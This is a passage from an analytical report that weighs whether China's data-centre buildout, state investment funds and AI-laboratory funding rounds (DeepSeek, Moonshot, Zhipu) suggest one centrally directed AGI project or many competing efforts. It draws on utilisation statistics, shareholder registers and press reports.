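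Private companies have recently been spending faster. *Good News! 4 Trillion Yuan! Investment Opportunities Are Here* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of 2026, 6.5 billion more than a year earlier. Tencent's capital spending was 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter alone, mainly for data centres and clusters of graphics chips. Even allowing for its other spending, Tencent probably spent much more on computing in three months than China Mobile did in six. That looks more like a commercial race than like any of the other three arrangements.

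Ma raises the possibility that the big technology companies also rely on state-backed data centres, which would help explain why American cloud giants outspend them by roughly eight to one. If so, the public is paying for machines that private companies use, and sorting computing by who paid for it would exaggerate how much of it serves the state.

The customers were supposed to be companies in the east, but many didn't want their data so far away, because distance adds delay and makes it harder to send an engineer. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, is more than 1,200 kilometres from Beijing, the city its data centres were meant to serve, and in 2021 those data centres were two-thirds idle. Ningxia still planned to increase its server racks from 30,000 in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025.

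### Five hundred computing centres

By November 2024 China had nearly 150 intelligent computing centres in operation and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. ChinaTalk and the article by Sheng Songcheng and his co-authors both use these numbers, which come from one investigation by *Science and Technology Daily*, so the two sources count as one piece of evidence. Guo puts the number of completed centres at more than 500 by the end of June 2026. If he is counting the same kind of centre, builders finished about as many as they had planned.

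Some counts are much larger because they include ordinary data centres. MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by mid-2025, according to w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025), which retells a Reuters investigation. Reuters also found from government procurement documents that state investment in such centres rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Another 12.4 billion followed in the first part of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang, which isn't a national hub. Meanwhile, local governments cancelled 11 projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the following year and a half.

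Shaanxi isn't a hub either, but it hoped to become one. It has built 22 large data centres and three big-data parks with the help of provincial subsidies, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian defence think tank. Officials' career incentives explain much of such behaviour.

Five hundred data centres are not necessarily too many, since a large country can use a lot of computing. We need to know whether anyone is using them before we can call them duplicates.

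### How much of it is idle

Published figures for the use of Chinese data centres range from 10 per cent to more than 70 per cent, and people on both sides quote the figures that support their case. Most of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish rack occupancy (how much of the rack space has servers in it) from compute utilisation (how much of the installed computing power is in use).

| Figure | What it measures | Where and when | Source |
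|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Use of capacity | The emptiest western data centres, about 2025 | The Strategist |
| Under 50% and under 30% | Rack occupancy, and use of the installed servers | One AI centre outside a western city, about late 2024 | Irene and Nick |
| About 30% | Compute utilisation | AI centres nationwide, 2025 | Guo |
| 36.8% | Compute utilisation | AI centres nationwide, June 2026 | Guo |
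| 10–15% | Compute utilisation | Companies' general-purpose computing centres, about June 2026 | Guo |
| About 58% | Rack occupancy | Data centres nationwide, some time before August 2026 | Sheng and his co-authors |
| 71.4% | Rack occupancy | Nationwide, end of June 2026 | The Korea Times |

The two measures multiply, so if half the racks in the second row's western centre hold servers and those servers work at 30 per cent of capacity, the centre does 15 per cent of the work it has room for. A centre can also score well on one measure and badly on the other. Guo reports that the biggest sites, with clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips, generally fill over 70 per cent of their racks but use 25 to 40 per cent of their servers' computing power.

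The difference between 58 and 71.4 per cent doesn't prove that occupancy has risen, because the lower figure comes from the consultancy Kezhi and the higher one from *Study Times*, and they may not cover the same data centres. Guo's two figures for compute utilisation are somewhat more comparable. China's AI computing capacity grew by more than a third in the first half of 2026, so if utilisation rose from 30 to 36.8 per cent, the amount of computing in use grew by about two thirds. Demand was growing fast, even though most of the machines were idle.

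Mixing the measures can make China look worse than it is. The Strategist contrasts its figure of 20 to 30 per cent with a policy goal of more than 60. Sheng and his co-authors describe an official threshold of 60 per cent for rack occupancy, and if this is the goal The Strategist means, it is comparing two different quantities. Guo compares China's 36.8 per cent utilisation with a vacancy rate of 1 per cent in North American data centres. Vacancy measures empty space, so the nearest Chinese equivalent is the 28.6 per cent of racks with nothing in them, which is still far above the North American rate.

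### Why advanced chips are scarce all the same

In June 2026 *Banyuetan*, a magazine that Xinhua runs for the Party's propaganda department, reported in a headline that shortages of computing power and idle capacity coexist. This can happen because not every rack is suitable for training a large model.

Some of the data centres are unsuitable for AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The Korea Times, says that older data centres often can't physically take AI servers and are expensive to convert. An owner may therefore have thousands of empty racks that an AI laboratory can't use. In March 2026, some of the western hubs still provided mainly general-purpose computing, according to an MIIT newspaper quoted by ChinaTalk.

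Other data centres have adequate buildings but chips that few customers want. Guo writes that centres with Nvidia chips or Huawei's Ascend chips run close to full capacity and have already sold the capacity they are adding, while most of those with lesser brands stand idle. Customers avoid the lesser brands because moving a model to an unfamiliar chip takes months of work and may fail. Some top-end cards are in such demand that they have a market value of up to 70 per cent of their original price after five years.

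Demand has also changed since many of the centres opened. Their owners expected to store data or train models, but customers increasingly want to run finished models for people who are waiting for a reply. Guo says the delay between some regions and Shanghai reaches 100 milliseconds, while the most demanding uses need about 5. However, the NDRC's spokeswoman said in June that delays between the hubs, and from every province to the hubs, had fallen below 20 milliseconds, according to Huang (2026), in *NDRC: China's AI Computing Capacity Reached 1.88 Million Petaflops at End of March*. She was describing the main lines, and a customer's own connection may be slower.

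The national total for computing power hides these differences. Guo puts demand for high-end AI computing in 2026 at about 2,577 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), compared with a total supply of 2,185 in June. By the end of September supply had reached 2,592, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*, slightly more than Guo's figure for demand. *Study Times* still described high-end computing as scarce in late November, because a good part of the supply isn't high-end.

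The idle machines are weaker evidence against a single project than sceptics tend to assume, because a national AGI laboratory would have no use for a half-empty hall of second-rate chips in Ningxia. Who gets the good chips matters more. *Study Times* reports that leading internet companies have been buying up advanced chips and running them at full load. We would expect such purchases in a commercial race.

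### Beijing's attempts to take control

In early 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide review of data centres. According to w.media, the NDRC tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the NDRC also wanted to set conditions, such as a signed agreement with a customer and a minimum rate of use. The Strategist reports that Beijing ruled out new large data centres in cities where existing ones run below 50 per cent of capacity.

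These rules show that Beijing claims the power to refuse a local project, but not how often it has used that power. Reuters linked the cancellations to local governments' own worries about returns, and building continued. CCTV reports that China had more than 150 data-centre projects worth at least 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026. In August alone, Inner Mongolia signed 13 computing projects worth 136 billion yuan.

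A ban on small projects also pushes builders towards fewer and bigger ones, which should lower the effective number of sites over time. Any government that wanted to stop paying for empty buildings would set the same conditions, so they do little to separate the four hypotheses, though a foreign analyst might take the drop in sites as preparation for a single project.

The other sign of centralisation is the effort to link existing computing centres. Reuters reported in 2025 that MIIT and the three telecom companies were working on a state-run cloud service to sell surplus computing power. Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, told a conference that "everything will be handed over to our cloud", which would organise and schedule the work. He aimed for standard connections between public computing centres nationwide by 2028.

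MIIT's China Computing Power Platform covered ten provinces in August 2025 and was connecting all 31 a year later, according to *People's Posts and Telecommunications News* (September 2026). The newspaper says the platform makes it possible to take stock of the whole country's computing power, and that officials' problems had included scattered facilities and unclear inventories. Until recently, then, Beijing didn't have a reliable list of the country's computing resources. To put one laboratory first, an authority would have needed to know at least where the best chips were, even if it had no complete list.

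Officials can monitor much more of the country's computing capacity than they can schedule. The overseas edition of the *People's Daily* reported in September that more than 60 per cent of computing power was being monitored. *United Daily News* reported that the government's "computing internet" platform had pooled 362 exaflops by the end of that month, which is 14 per cent of the national total if the two figures cover the same kind of machine. Pooling capacity does not put it fully under government control, since an owner can offer spare capacity on a shared platform and keep the right to withdraw it.

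Efforts to link the data centres also duplicate one another. The monitoring figure seems to come from a trial platform for the national network, which has a different name from both the MIIT platform and the computing internet. *Yicai* reported that the November roadmap from three central agencies still listed "a unified national platform" for monitoring and scheduling as something to build. Linking different makes of chip is also technically hard, and Guo says efficiency drops sharply when they work together.

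### Two trillion yuan or four

The 2 trillion yuan draft plan reported in Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* in June 2026 would go much further than linking existing machines. Central borrowing and state funds would pay for most of the new data centres, and state telecom companies would run most of them. The planners hoped to connect the centres into one network by 2028. Including the power grid could raise the total to at least $735 billion.

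The NDRC's estimate of 4 trillion yuan, which its spokesman Jiang Yi gave at a press conference seven weeks later, is twice as large. In Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), he said that the industry relies mainly on enterprise investment, which would leave enormous room for private money. *Securities Times*' *A Clear Signal on the 4 Trillion Yuan Computing Network* (2026) and Liu (2026), in *Computing Network to Bring 4 Trillion Yuan in New Direct Investment*, are more careful about the source and attribute the number to estimates by unnamed "relevant institutions". It is a forecast of total spending from all sources, which the government has not promised to fund.

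Bloomberg's figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which the NDRC's evidently includes. If the draft network is part of the 4 trillion, state-funded data centres would account for half of that total. That could still fit with "mainly enterprises", because China Mobile, though state-controlled, is an enterprise. It fits less well with what another official said in August. Guo Mingjun, who works on the economics of computing at the NDRC's information centre, said the investment would come mainly from outside government, according to HK01's *China's First All-Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster Enters Service*.

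Bloomberg's number may also be less new than it seemed. A week before its report, Anue's *China Launches “Six Networks” Super-Infrastructure* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese financial site, said that investment in the computing network would exceed 400 billion yuan in 2026 and might pass 2 trillion in five years. Anue presented this as expected investment from all sources. If Bloomberg's sources were describing the same total, the new part of their story was that central borrowing would pay for most of it. In 2022, the NDRC had already estimated that the clusters would cost 400 billion yuan a year.

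The same article mentions 1.3 trillion yuan in special treasury bonds, local bonds and other official financing for all six infrastructure networks that Beijing is building, which include water, electricity and logistics, but doesn't specify over how many years. That amount could easily pay for most of a 2 trillion yuan computing network as well as the other five if it is one year's support, but not if it is the support for the whole five-year plan.

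Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, noted on the day of the Bloomberg report that neither the NDRC nor the finance ministry had announced such a programme. Nine days later, according to Huang, the NDRC's spokeswoman said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. Beijing has since confirmed the network several times, including in guidelines that the Party and the State Council issued in October, which Ginger River Review describes, and in the national plan for digital development two weeks later. The published accounts of these documents mention neither the 2 trillion yuan nor the central borrowing that Bloomberg reported, and that funding plan remains unconfirmed.

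Some of the announced financing is spread widely. In September the Bank of China and its partners promised companies in the computing industry at least 300 billion yuan over the five-year plan, according to *Economic Information Daily*. The money is meant to support at least 100 major AI computing centres. If the total is 300 billion yuan, the centres would get an average of no more than about 3 billion yuan each, even if all of it went to them.

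### One laboratory or many customers

We can now sort the different sums by payer, recipient, site and user.

| Public or mixed money | Payer | Recipient | Site | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Data West Computing, to August 2024 | Companies, including state telecoms; government about a fifth | Many builders and operators | Eight hubs, half of them remote | Many companies; much capacity idle |
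| Draft network in Bloomberg's report, 2 trillion yuan | Mainly the central government | State telecoms; Huawei and other domestic suppliers | Nationwide | Open; health care, transport and city management mentioned |
| NDRC estimate, 4 trillion yuan | Mainly enterprises, state and private | Many | Nationwide | Mostly the companies' own customers, it seems |

The draft network is the most centralised of the three by payer, and probably by operator. If it goes ahead as Bloomberg describes, the effective number of payers for Chinese AI computing will drop, because one payer will control a much larger share of the money. The sites will stay dispersed. Only the column for users would identify a single AGI project, and the evidence there points to many customers.

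More than 10,000 companies have registered on the national platform's marketplace, where over 200 providers offer computing, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The main users of Hubei's computing vouchers are in chip design, health care, technology and animation, an official there told *United Daily News*. Ulanqab, where competing companies have built side by side, plans to become a "capital of tokens" serving model training and use nationwide, *Lianhe Zaobao* reports.

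A long list of customers can hide concentrated use. Suppose one laboratory used half of the network's computing power and 9,999 other companies shared the rest equally. The network could truthfully advertise 10,000 users, but the effective number of users would be 4. The published figures count accounts and products and don't show how much computing each customer gets.

Of the two clusters we know most about, the larger is in Zhengzhou. It has 100,000 domestic AI chips and is used for more than 300 kinds of task in 26 fields, including new materials and drugs, according to HK01. A newer cluster in the Guangdong hub, with about 10,000 chips, is for developing large AI models. A China Telecom manager there said it could cut the time needed to train a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months. If officials in Beijing were putting one model ahead of everything else, we would expect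 them to train it on the larger cluster and move drug research to the smaller one. The Zhengzhou cluster may suit scientific work better, and officials have good reason to publicise its most appealing uses, but a laboratory trying to train a model quickly would want its capacity.

It is harder to find out who uses the private data centres in the hubs. A data-centre executive told the Jamestown Foundation in 2024 that his firm had a subsidiary in one of the programme's remote hubs, and that somebody was probably training AI models there on Nvidia chips that American export controls restrict. He apparently didn't name the customer. If even a data centre's operator is unsure how it is being used, a foreign analyst working from satellite photographs has little chance of identifying the users.

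Control of the national network could still shift without any new construction. Chen Yili said in 2025 that users would need to think only about how much computing they wanted, not which chips did the work. In such a system, a scheduling rule could give one laboratory priority without showing up in any budget or on any map. The rule's value would depend on how well engineers can train one model across several sites and how many good chips the owners agree to connect.

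## Who pays for the leading AI laboratories

Data-centre operators rarely publish who uses their chips, but Chinese companies have to register their shareholders, so we can often find out who owns a laboratory even when we can't find out whose machines it runs on. If the central government had a single AGI project, we might expect its money to dominate at least one leading laboratory and give it control there. DeepSeek is the best laboratory to check, because its cheap models made Chinese AI famous in early 2025 and it raised more than 150 billion yuan in 2026.

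### The national funds

The central government has several funds that buy stakes in technology companies. The largest is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, whose owners include the finance ministry and state banks. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts its first phase at 138.7 billion yuan, its second, in 2019, at 204 billion and its third, in 2024, at 344 billion. The first phase backed the contract chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and equipment suppliers such as NAURA.

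In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its export controls on chips, China's industry ministry (MIIT) and finance ministry set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which invests in young companies along the whole AI supply chain. Less than a year later, the state planning agency (NDRC) and the finance ministry launched a venture capital guidance fund that also covers quantum technology and pharmaceuticals. It works through three regional funds for the Beijing area, the Yangtze Delta, and the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong and Hong Kong. The regional funds have signed more than 25 deals.

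*AI Investments by Three National Funds* (2026), an investment newsletter that the Chinese portal Sina republished, describes two older funds as well.

| Fund | Sponsor | Size in yuan | What it invests in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | Central government | 344 billion | Chips and the equipment to make them |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | MIIT and the finance ministry | 60.06 billion | AI only, from computing to robots |
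| National venture capital guidance fund | NDRC and the finance ministry | 100 billion | Start-ups in AI, chips, quantum technology and drugs |
| China Internet Investment Fund | The internet regulator and the finance ministry | 100 billion planned, 30.1 billion paid in | 100 companies, at least 36 of them in AI |
| China Mobile's industry fund | China Mobile | 26 billion | 58 projects, about 43 of them in AI, quantum technology or robots |

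Adding up the third column would count some money twice, because the country's chip fund, the Big Fund, supplied almost all the money in its dedicated AI fund. According to the newsletter, the Big Fund's third phase contributed 60 billion of the AI fund's 60.06 billion yuan.

The funds also invest in the same companies. The AI fund, the China Internet Investment Fund and China Mobile's fund all own part of Galbot, which makes humanoid robots. Officials may have agreed to share the cost, or each fund may have separately wanted to invest in a fashionable company. In quantum computing, China Mobile's fund has backed nine companies that together cover most of the rival designs. The selection looks deliberate, but a state telecom company made it, and nothing suggests that Beijing picked the nine.

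Wang adds that managers of national guidance funds rarely invest directly and usually leave the choice of companies to regional governments or private venture capital firms. Dozens of people can therefore decide where money from a single payer in Beijing goes.

### What the AI fund has bought

In October 2026 an MIIT official said the AI fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects, but didn't name them or say how much they had cost. The newsletter identified about 16 investments from company registrations and press reports, with about 5.4 billion yuan of disclosed spending. That is 9 per cent of the fund, which was 21 months into a planned life of 13 years.

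Three of the reported stakes are in well-known model developers, and the evidence for them varies. It is strongest for Kling, a video-generation business that the short-video company Kuaishou spun out. Kuaishou told the Hong Kong stock exchange that the AI fund would pay 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 per cent of Kling, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). The fund also got redemption rights, which a private investor might ask for too. These rights usually let an investor demand its money back if the company misses an agreed target, such as a stock-market listing.

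The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said the fund had invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek Completes Its First Funding Round* in *United Daily News*. The newsletter puts the investment at 980 million yuan, nearly the same amount, for 0.28 per cent of the company.

The AI fund's stake in Moonshot, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, is less certain. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July at a valuation of $35 billion. The South Korean newspaper article *Moonshot AI, Riding the Success of Kimi K3, Attracts 5 Trillion Won* (Min, 2026) says the AI fund was reportedly a main investor. The newsletter says the AI fund led the round but gives no amount. *National Business Daily* confirmed the size of the round through a person close to Moonshot and didn't mention the AI fund. Moonshot's register of shareholders did change that month, but the new state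 investor named in a report on the Phoenix news site was a vehicle of the national social security fund. That report came out three weeks before news of the $3.5 billion, so it may concern an earlier round.

Kling accounts for 26 per cent of the AI fund's disclosed spending and DeepSeek for 18 per cent. Without prices for the other stakes, the effective number of recipients could be anywhere from 2.4, if one company received all the rest, to 8.2, if 14 companies shared it equally. The fund paid more for a small stake in Kling, a video generator, than for its stake in DeepSeek, which would be strange if the fund were at the centre of an AGI project. But it may not have spent the other 54.7 billion yuan yet, and if it gave all of that to one laboratory, the effective number would fall to about 1.2.

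### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that Liang changed his mind about outside money in April 2026, after the American company Anthropic previewed its Mythos model and he concluded that matching it would take far more data and computing power. Reuters reported that he also wanted to improve employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

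The press reported two large figures for DeepSeek's funding, about $7.4 billion in June and nearly $16 billion in October, which refer to separate rounds. Anhui Korrun, a Chinese luggage maker, told the stock exchange in July that a fund it had invested in had bought a stake in DeepSeek, and that the investors had paid by 17 June. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *Has DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Funding Round Closed?*, reports that the second round began in mid-July and went through a new partnership, founded in August. Thirty-one new partners appeared in its registration in November.

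The table combines figures from Liu, *DeepSeek's Second Funding Round Lands* (Zheng, 2026) and *Details of DeepSeek's Second Round* (*United Daily News*), which summarises an investigation by the American outlet The Information. Amounts are in billions of yuan.

| Investor | First round, June | Second round, October |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | – |
| Tencent, which runs WeChat | 10 | 10 |
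| CATL, a battery maker | 5 | 10 |
| China Mobile | – | 8 |
| CITIC Securities, a state-backed broker | – | 8 |
| Monolith, a venture capital firm | 3 | 7.5 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 | – |
| Others | about 12 | about 62 |
| Total | about 51 | about 105.5 |
| State-linked share | 2% | 27% |
| Effective number of payers | 4.4–4.9 | 19–20 |

DeepSeek hasn't confirmed these amounts, but we can check some of them against the November registration, which gives each investor's percentage of the new partnership but not the price it paid. Tencent has 9.5653 per cent, China Mobile 7.6522 and Monolith 7.1740. Dividing each investor's reported amount by its percentage gives a total of about 104.5 billion yuan in all three cases, within 1 per cent of the reported total. Details of the round had leaked before the registration appeared, so the match is good evidence that the leak was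 accurate.

The second round was spread very widely among investors. Tencent and CATL were the biggest, with less than a tenth each. The others included the delivery company Meituan, the phone maker vivo, the car maker Geely and the household appliance maker Midea. A disguised national project might also fund one laboratory through many investors, so we need to know who controls the laboratory.

### Who controls DeepSeek

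Outside investors other than the AI fund put their money into partnerships that Liang manages, rather than buying shares in DeepSeek itself, and they have no votes. First-round investors also had to agree not to sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.

Hangzhou Chengce, a small company 99 per cent owned by Liang, is the managing partner of both partnerships. Its share of the second fell from 83.33 per cent to 0.0001 per cent when the 31 investors joined, but it continued to make the decisions. An index of funding shares would therefore give almost no weight to the partner in charge.

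Liang owned nearly 90 per cent of DeepSeek before the first funding round. ITHome's *DeepSeek's New Round Closes, and Liang Wenfeng Keeps Absolute Control* cites an estimate that he still holds 67.42 per cent, directly and indirectly.

The AI fund is the exception because it invested in DeepSeek directly, can vote and is free to sell. It has little voting power with 0.28 per cent of the shares, and its money made up 0.6 per cent of the two rounds, though its terms may be a sign that Beijing wanted a say in the company. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang himself was the largest backer of the first round, despite speculation that the Big Fund would lead it. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek's only aim was to make its models more intelligent. The company's commitment to AGI comes from Liang, its founder and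 majority shareholder, and predates the state's investment.

Shareholder lists do not capture every kind of control. Beijing can pressure a founder, or decide which data centres and imported chips a company may use, without owning shares. The lists do show that the state has not bought control of DeepSeek, though not whether it has tried.

### How much of the money is the state's

State-linked investors supplied 2 per cent of DeepSeek's first round and 27 per cent of the second. Their contribution rose from roughly 1 billion yuan to more than 28 billion in about four months. Of all the laboratories' funding, this looks the most like Beijing gathering resources around a national champion.

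CITIC Securities and China Mobile may also have invested for commercial reasons. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* reports that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare its stock-market listing. A broker that expects a listing to succeed has good reason to buy shares beforehand. China Mobile sells cloud computing and may want DeepSeek's models for its customers. Private investors were just as eager. According to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and took in about 100 billion.

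The investment terms also count against central direction. *DeepSeek's Second Round Adds 31 Shareholders*, in *World Journal*, reports that investors could negotiate almost nothing and received limited information. Some state investors stayed out because of the holding structure. An authority running DeepSeek as its own project would be unlikely to let the laboratory make its agencies silent partners, or to let some of them decline to invest.

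Over DeepSeek's two funding rounds, technology companies supplied 41.9 per cent of the money, venture capital and private equity firms 26.5 per cent, state-linked investors 18.8 per cent and Liang 12.8 per cent. But private firms often manage public money. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Wency Chen, 2026) cites data showing that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. If 90 per cent of the venture capital and private equity money in DeepSeek also came from the state, the state's share would rise from 18.8 per cent to about 43 per cent.

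The 43 per cent figure is probably too high, because some of the venture money came from listed companies such as Anhui Korrun and the game developer Perfect World, which joined through special funds. Even 43 per cent is less than half, and far below the state's usual share of Chinese private equity. The country's most valuable AI start-up seems to depend less on public money than an ordinary Chinese start-up.

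The result also depends on whether we count state investors separately. In the second round, the effective number of payers is 19 or 20 if China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities and the other state investors are counted separately. If we assume that somebody in Beijing decides for all of them, they become a single investor with 27 per cent and the number drops to about 9. But some state investors chose to stay out, which suggests that nobody was deciding for all of them.

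### Several cities, one company

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, has taken public money from lower levels of government. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, spun the company out of his laboratory in 2019. By mid-2025 it had raised about $1.25 billion from Chinese technology giants, private investors and state-backed funds, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Mint republished. In March 2025 alone, Zhipu announced 500 million yuan from a state company in Zhuhai, 300 million from Chengdu, and more than 1 billion from a round that included Hangzhou's state investors.

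Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, which are in three different provinces and far from Beijing, all funded Zhipu within a month. Competition between local officials explains this at least as well as an instruction from the central government, because a stake in a famous AI company may also bring the city a local office. The three investments total about $250 million, or at most a fifth of what Zhipu had raised by then.

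In January 2026 Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, becoming the first Chinese developer of large models to go public. The cities had bought shares that they could one day sell, so their payments differed from a grant to a national laboratory.

How typical is Zhipu? The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, who produced the $184 billion estimate of government venture capital for AI firms, compared government funds with private ones. They found that government funds invested across more of the country and chose firms with weaker signs of promise, yet these firms later grew faster than those private funds chose. Private funds often invested in a firm after a government fund had, especially when the government fund came from the firm's home town.

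The geographical result fits diffuse subsidy best, since we would expect the managers of a single project to go where the strongest researchers already were. Private funds also tend to follow state funds. If a state fund invests first and ten private funds join later, the list of shareholders may look like a campaign that Beijing organised, when the private funds only saw the state's investment as a good sign. The data end in 2023, so we can't use them to judge how the national AI fund behaves.

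### Laboratories that belong to cities

State-backed research institutes raise less money from investors, so their finances are harder to follow. The city of Beijing supports BIGAI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the latter of which it launched with the science ministry in 2018. Shanghai's government backs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has a national designation and receives provincial and municipal funding.

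Each of the three cities has at least one institute that its own government helps fund. If the central government wanted one national laboratory, these institutes would be easier to merge than DeepSeek or Moonshot because they have no private shareholders to compensate. It has let all of the institutes continue. It may have deliberately chosen to keep several teams, or perhaps no ministry wants to take a laboratory away from Shanghai.

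### A cluster with new arrivals

DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) describes talent, capital and policy support gathering around the centre of political power. The laboratories are geographically concentrated, although DeepSeek has its headquarters in Hangzhou. The *Wall Street Journal* article points to Tsinghua as an explanation: Tang taught there, Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin was his student, and two more former Tsinghua researchers founded model companies in Shanghai. Start-ups also gather around good universities in other countries.

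The number of developers is still growing. In October, The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three major companies from other parts of the technology industry had started developing their own large models, apparently the phone maker Xiaomi, the game studio miHoYo and Meituan. With DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance and iFlytek, that makes at least ten companies. Each newcomer needs engineers and advanced chips, which are both scarce. A single authority with first claim on them would have good reason to stop a game studio from developing its own model.

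The ten companies vary widely in value. Jiang's figures for June 2026 put Z.ai's market value at $95 billion, DeepSeek's valuation at about $59 billion, Moonshot's at $30 billion and MiniMax's at $17.7 billion. Z.ai had 47 per cent of the total for these four, and their effective number was 3.0, meaning that value was as concentrated as it would be among three equal companies. These figures measure the companies' value, not the funding they received.

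DeepSeek is even further ahead in money raised in 2026. Moonshot raised over $3.9 billion in its first four rounds of the year, according to etnet's *Moonshot to Complete $2 Billion Funding Round* (2026). July's $3.5 billion brings its total to about 50 billion yuan, while DeepSeek raised about 136 billion yuan from outside investors. DeepSeek got 73 per cent of what the two raised, and the effective number for the pair is 1.6. If the trend continued, investors could concentrate China's AI money in one laboratory without help from Beijing.

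The same investors often back both Moonshot and DeepSeek. Meituan's investment fund led Moonshot's funding round in May and joined DeepSeek's in October, while Meituan was developing its own model. China Mobile also invested in both laboratories.

The limited evidence on chips points to private suppliers. Moonshot reportedly has an agreement with Alibaba for access to roughly 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to Leung in *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August*. TechNode reported that MiniMax had raised the limit on its spending with Alibaba's cloud business to $1.2 billion. Alibaba develops models that compete with both, so in these two cases it was deciding how many chips its rivals could rent, and presumably what to charge them.

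### A portfolio, but how managed?

The AI fund has bought small stakes in several competing companies, a pattern that fits a single project badly. General Groves also paid for rival methods in the Manhattan Project, but he could close a plant and move its staff. Nobody has reported the AI fund moving money or engineers from Moonshot to DeepSeek, and its stake in DeepSeek is too small to force such a move there.

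Reports of a central fund with stakes in competitors fit the managed portfolio better. Min reports that MIIT and six other bodies plan to choose teams through open competition for 24 innovation tasks in fields that include AI, humanoid robots and computing. The agencies say they will give technical ability and commercial prospects priority over a company's size or number of patents. Wang argues that the apparent bubble in Chinese AI is industrial policy, with the state funding many young companies and accepting that most will fail, as it did with solar panels and electric cars. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years.

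The claim that Beijing manages a portfolio of laboratories is weak. Managing them would require the power to change what happens to them, and the AI fund's 980 million yuan makes little difference to DeepSeek, which raised more than 150 billion. A commercial race, which state companies joined late and on the founder's terms, is a simpler explanation for the financing of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Zhipu's money from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu looks like diffuse subsidy.

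The central government has been renewing its support for the chip industry for over a decade, and the third phase of the Big Fund alone is nearly six times the size of the AI fund. Beijing may well be managing a portfolio of chip makers while mostly watching the laboratories compete. That would fit its decision to restrict imports of Nvidia's H200, which helped the chip makers but hurt the laboratories.

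The case of DeepSeek could still change quickly. Hangzhou Chengce, the small company that manages the two partnerships, controls all the money that came in through them. If a state body took over Liang's 99 per cent stake in Hangzhou Chengce, one change in the company register would give it control of the outside investors' shares in DeepSeek, worth more than 100 billion yuan, without changing the list of who had paid.

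## How one project could be paid for through many budgets, and which signs would still show it

A state takeover of DeepSeek would appear in the company register, but a project that Beijing funded directly might not appear as a whole anywhere, because the government could divide the bill among ministries, provinces, state companies and the armed forces. It has funded supercomputers this way before, without much secrecy, and the history of China's national supercomputing centres shows how easily outsiders can mistake a central programme for a city's own purchase.

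### Ways to divide the bill

The simplest way to spread one project across many budgets is to make local governments match central money. Suppose a ministry pays half the cost of a programme and ten provinces pay a twentieth each. The effective number of payers is 3.6. If the ministry sends its half through the provinces' budgets as transfers, each province seems to have paid a tenth, and the number rises to 10, even though the ministry has the same control in both cases.

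State telecom operators could hide a project without any new budget item. If officials told China Mobile to reserve half of its new machines for one laboratory, the company's reported spending would stay the same. It would lose some rent if the laboratory paid less than other customers, but an outsider would have trouble finding the loss in such large accounts.

A project could also lease machines in ordinary data centres. A tender notice from Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, suggests how little an outsider would see. In it, a company seeks a contractor to maintain a cluster of 128 AI servers, which it built under the district's AI plan for 2024 and 2025. The servers are in another province, in Gui'an, the part of Guizhou where East Data West Computing began. The company rents them out, and the contractor must send engineers to work in the customers' offices. Both sides must keep the users,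 the equipment, its suppliers and the rental prices confidential.

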